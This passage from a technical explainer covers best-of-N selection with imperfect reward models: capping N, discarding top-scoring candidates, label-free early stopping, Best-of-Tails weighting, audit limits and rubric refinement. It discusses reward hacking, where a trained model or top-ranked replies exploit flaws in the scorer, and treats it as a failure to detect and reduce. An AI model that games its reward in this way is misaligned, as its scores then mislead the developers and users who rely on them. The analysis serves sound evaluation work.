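The rule's accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over the correct replies. With k = 0, this is the formula that Gui and colleagues use for best-of-N, and the same counting works for trimming. One set of labels is therefore enough to evaluate every N up to K and every number of discards. The results for the five answers about the price of the coat are as follows.

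| Rule | Chance of a correct answer |
| --- | --- |
| Best-of-1 or best-of-2 | 60% |
| Best-of-3 | 40% |
| Best-of-4 | 20% |
| Best-of-5 | 0% |
| Draw three, discard the highest-scoring | 100% |

One prompt gives little information about a scorer, so the developer averages results over hundreds of prompts. The rule that does best on those prompts will look better than it is, because of the winner's curse. The developer should therefore choose the rule on half the prompts and measure its benefit on the other half.

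### Choosing a cap on separate data

Gui and colleagues did this for a cap on N, using their 65 combinations of reward model and task with 32 replies per prompt. On the first half of the prompts, they compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring replies with that of all 32. If the top four were less accurate, they chose the best cap from eight values between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then measured the result on the second half and repeated the test with the halves swapped, which gave 130 trials.

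A cap chosen on one half clearly helped on the other in only nine trials, eight of them in Python programming. The next table compares three warning signs. The AUC is the probability that a sign is stronger in a random trial where a cap helped than in a random trial where it didn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Average precision is higher when fewer false alarms come with the true ones, and guessing would give about 0.07.

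| Warning sign | AUC | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top four less accurate than all 32 | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Scorer often ranks wrong replies above correct ones | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Wide spread among the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.057 |

The first two signs have nearly equal AUCs, and the difference could be chance. The scorers that failed at the top were also poor at ranking in general, although in theory a scorer can rank most pairs correctly and still fail there. A developer who has measured ordinary ranking accuracy on the right task therefore already has most of the available warning of this failure. Results for the top two and top eight replies, with AUCs of 0.972 and 0.976, were similar to those for the top four.

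Across all 65 combinations, the caps raised accuracy by an average of 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.68 for soft selection tuned on the same labels. That difference could also be chance. Almost all of the gain came from the six combinations with bad top scores, where both methods gained about 9.2 points.

In four of those six, accuracy was highest at N = 1, so the best cap amounted to ignoring the scorer. The audit mostly found scorers that a developer should replace. Gui and colleagues didn't test trimming, though they could have done so with the same labels and the formula above.

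### Stopping early without labels

Labels are expensive for many tasks, so some methods try to detect the danger from the scores alone. Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop drawing candidates. It builds on their analysis of cases where the scores of wrong answers are lower on average than those of correct answers but vary more.

1. Draw candidates one at a time and score them.
2. Fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores so far. Treat the curve with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the wrong ones.
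3. If the lower curve is wider, estimate the turning point n* by putting the means and standard deviations of the two curves into the formula from the third section.
4. Stop once the number of candidates has reached both n* and 32, and return the highest-scoring one.

The rule has a minimum of 32 because the approximation behind the formula is poor for small batches. This minimum can make the rule stop too late. In the earlier example with means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, accuracy peaks at five candidates, fewer than the minimum.

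The next table compares drawing all 8,192 candidates with stopping early. In each pair of figures, the first is for the full batch.

| Reward model | All problems | Problems with reward hacking | Candidates saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 39.5%, 39.4% | 4.9%, 8.6% | 28% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 37.5%, 37.6% | 17.9%, 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 37.3%, 37.3% | 3.7%, 7.9% | 28% |
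| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 34.3%, 35.0% | 5.7%, 11.6% | 32% |

Early stopping saved a fifth to a third of the candidate budget with almost no loss of overall accuracy, but it recovered only part of the accuracy lost on the problems with reward hacking. For Skywork Qwen3 8B, drawing 512 candidates for every problem gave 16.1% accuracy on those problems, nearly twice that of early stopping, and saved 94% of the budget. However, it lowered overall accuracy by about two points, because many other problems still benefited from more draws.

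The rule can fail if the higher curve doesn't represent the correct answers. When Yano and colleagues checked the labels, wrong answers had the higher average score in 11% of cases. Stopping is harmful mainly when correct answers have the lower average but the larger spread, because accuracy would then recover with more draws. This combination occurred in 1.4% of cases. Requiring the averages to differ by at least one point reduced this to 0.4% and kept about four-fifths of the cases where stopping could help.

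These checks used the average scores of answers already known to be correct or wrong. They don't show that the two fitted curves match those groups. The curves could instead separate long answers from short ones, particularly when the scores have no clear gap.

The rule also returns the highest-scoring candidate even when the fitted curves imply that another is more likely to be correct. As the third section showed, two such curves are enough to calculate each candidate's chance of being correct. Someone who trusted the fit could use it to reject individual top-scoring candidates, but Yano and colleagues didn't try this.

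### Adjusting the caution for each prompt

*Best-of-Tails* keeps the number of candidates fixed and changes how strongly the system favours high scores. It first divides every score by the highest possible score, so that the scores lie between 0 and 1. It then measures how closely the best candidates crowd towards 1. If r₁ is the highest score, r₂ the second highest and so on, the measure, known as the Hill estimator, is

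κ = average of log( (1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_i) ) for the top K candidates

where K is about √N. With 16 candidates, K is 4. If the four highest scores are 0.98, 0.96, 0.92 and 0.90 and the fifth is 0.80, then κ is 1.38. If the four highest are 0.70, 0.62, 0.56 and 0.52 and the fifth is 0.50, κ is 0.24.

The paper calls the first pattern, in which many scores are close to a maximum, a heavy tail. Unlike "heavy-tailed error", this term doesn't directly describe mistakes.

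The method turns κ into a setting α between 1 and 2, and picks each candidate with probability proportional to a weight:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

weight = (1 + (α − 1) · score / λ)^(1/(α − 1))

Here κ₀ is the median of κ over many prompts, and λ sets the overall strength of selection. As α approaches 1, the weights become those of soft best-of-N. At α = 2 they increase linearly, as in the chi-squared rule, although the published algorithm omits the threshold that rule subtracts first. The next table shows, for λ = 0.1, how much more likely the system is to pick a candidate that scores 1 than one that scores 0.5.

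| α | Ratio of the two chances |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 148 |
| 1.1 | 18 |
| 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 1.8 |

A prompt with the median κ gets α = 1.5, which caps its ratio at 4 however small λ is. The method is therefore conservative on at least half of all prompts.

The experiments covered three small language models and four reward models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Another test used open-ended requests, with a separate reward model standing in for human preference. Batches went up to 1,024 candidates. With one pairing of language model and reward model, the method beat best-of-N, soft best-of-N and the chi-squared rule on the harder mathematics problems. With other pairings, it matched best-of-N where high scores were reliable and the chi-squared rule where they weren't.

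The paper warns that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 candidates, and that the formula for α is a heuristic that can give a poor value when the scores have several peaks. κ also depends on the value chosen as the maximum score. In the first example, raising that maximum from 1 to 1.1 would lower κ from 1.38 to 0.65. Many reward models have no fixed maximum, which is one reason Gui and colleagues couldn't include the method in their comparison.

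The method can't trim even with a perfect estimate of κ, because its weights always rise with the score. It is therefore subject to the same ceiling as the other soft rules when the top candidates are worthless.

### Identical scores, opposite answers

Scores alone can't show whether high-scoring answers are correct. Suppose half of a model's answers get scores from a bell curve with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the other half from one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. The overall distribution of scores is the same whether the first half is correct and the second wrong, or the other way round.

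Any rule that uses only the scores picks from the first group with the same probability p in both cases. Its accuracy is p in one case and 1 − p in the other, so its average accuracy over the two is 50%. Best-of-1,000 is right 21% of the time in the first case and 79% in the second. A developer should avoid large batches in the first case and use them in the second, but cannot tell from the scores which case applies.

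Methods without labels avoid this by making an assumption about the scorer. The early-stopping rule assumes that correct answers score higher on average, which was true in 89% of the cases Yano and colleagues checked. This is useful evidence, but it came from labels on other data, and a developer with a new task can't be sure it applies there.

The analysis behind *Best-of-Tails* takes the scorer's average error as given and compares how much each way of weighting the candidates would gain or lose. It doesn't claim that crowded scores are less justified by the candidates' quality. Score spread's poor AUC of 0.355 is a reason for caution about signals of this kind, though Gui and colleagues measured the upper tail differently.

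### What a finite pool can miss

Labels have their own limit, because an audit can reveal only defects that show up in batches of the size it examines. Suppose two scorers have identical quality curves except among the top share δ of replies. If none of N draws falls in that share, best-of-N does equally well on average with both. At least one draw falls there with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, so the difference in average quality is at most

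(best quality − worst quality) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N)

With 32 replies per prompt, 72.5% of pools contain no reply from the top 1% of scores. A defect that affects only rarer scores can be nearly impossible to detect. In the next table, average quality equals the score quantile, except that the top 0.01% of replies under one scorer are worthless.

| N | Sound scorer | Top 0.01% worthless |
| --- | --- | --- |
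| 32 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.980 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.904 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 0.368 |

The second scorer's results improve until N is about 100, so an audit with 32 replies per prompt would show a rising curve and no reason for concern. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that, for any curve an audit produces, some other scorer would match it arbitrarily closely up to the audit's pool size but fall back to average quality in larger batches. They advise against extrapolating any rising curve beyond that size.

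To solve this, the developer needs more replies per prompt, not just more prompts with 32 replies each. Five hundred prompts with 32 replies each contain about 160 replies from the top 1%, but the developer can't identify them from the audit, because a reply can rank first of 32 without being near the top 1%.

That need not require many more labels. If the developer draws and scores 1,000 replies per prompt, the ten highest-scoring are roughly the top 1%. Labelling one of those ten and one from just below them takes two labels per prompt. With 500 prompts, the difference in accuracy between the two bands has a standard error of at most about three percentage points, so the audit would reliably detect a large gap but could miss one of five points.

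### Improving the scorer at the top

A developer can use labels to make the highest scores more reliable instead of using them to decide which scores to avoid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that accuracy matters most among the highest scores. They assume that scores are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and apply the formula for training with a KL penalty, so a reply at quantile u becomes more common in proportion to e^(u/β). With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained model's replies come from what used to be the top 10%. In their calculations, a scorer that ranked only the top 10% correctly still gave nearly ideal results at moderate levels of training. The same logic applies to best-of-N, since 97% of the winners of 32 draws come from the top 10%.

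Their scorer is a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the score is the weighted share. Two strong replies often meet the same criteria and tie, so the team refined each rubric in rounds. In each round:

1. The current rubric scores a set of replies written by stronger models.
2. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring replies and identifies what distinguishes them.
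3. It adds that difference to the rubric as a new or sharper criterion.

In a medical example, two good answers were tied until the rubric required them to say that urgent imaging was needed to confirm the diagnosis, which only one did.

Zhang and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each rubric and measured how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of a stronger version of the same model. The second column of the table shows how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of high-quality replies.

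| Rubric | Agreement on high-quality pairs | Win rate, health | Win rate, finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not refined | 40.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good replies | 42.2% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of excellent replies | 45.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of excellent replies | 49.2% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs from a wider range of models | 47.9% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

Comparing excellent replies helped more than comparing good ones. The trained model's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351. Accuracy on weaker replies changed much less, from 66.2% to at most 69.8%.

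Even the best rubric tied or disagreed with GPT-4.1 on half of the high-quality pairs. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the win rates partly measure how well the rubrics captured its preferences. Refinement delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Quality peaked early in training and then fell quickly with the original rubrics, but fell only late with the best refined ones.

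The experiment tested training, not selection among candidates, but repairing the scorer could also improve selection more than trimming does. In the example with a worthless top 5%, discarding the top ten of 100 raises average quality to 0.88, while a complete repair of the scorer would raise it to 0.99. A partial repair might only move the bad replies to a different part of the ranking, so the developer would have to audit the new scorer before relying on it.

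### A worked decision

Suppose a team plans to use best-of-100 for a programming assistant and can check programs by running tests. It could proceed as follows.

1. Collect 500 prompts typical of what users ask. For each one, draw 100 programs from the model that will answer users, score them with the planned scorer in its normal message format, and run the tests.
2. Split the prompts into two halves. On the first half, calculate accuracy for a short list of caps on N, and for discarding 2, 5, 10 or 20 of 100.
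3. Take the best cap and the best amount of trimming, and compare both with best-of-100 on the second half.

Suppose the results are these invented figures.

| Rule | First half | Second half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-100 | 53% | 52% |
| Best-of-8 | 60% | 58% |
| Discard ten of 100 | 65% | 60% |

Trimming's advantage shrinks from 12 points to 8 on the second half, as expected after picking the best of several rules. Of the 250 prompts in that half, trimming is right and best-of-100 wrong on 36, and the reverse is true on 16. This gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points for the advantage, so best-of-100 is probably the wrong choice.

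Trimming is two points ahead of best-of-8, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 250 prompts. Best-of-8 needs 92 fewer programs per prompt, so the team should cap N at 8. If trimming had scored 70% on the second half, its 12-point lead would probably justify generating the extra programs, and the team should discard the top ten.

If accuracy had fallen as soon as N exceeded 1, the scorer would be doing harm throughout its range, and the team should return a single program without selection until it has a better scorer. If no alternative had beaten best-of-100 on the first half, the team should keep best-of-100, but it would need a new audit before drawing more than 100 programs or after changing the model, the scorer or the kind of task.

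When people have to do the labelling, the team can save effort by comparing only two rules. To compare discarding the top ten of 100 replies with best-of-100, it needs labels for only the first- and eleventh-ranked replies to each prompt, or 500 labels for 250 prompts.
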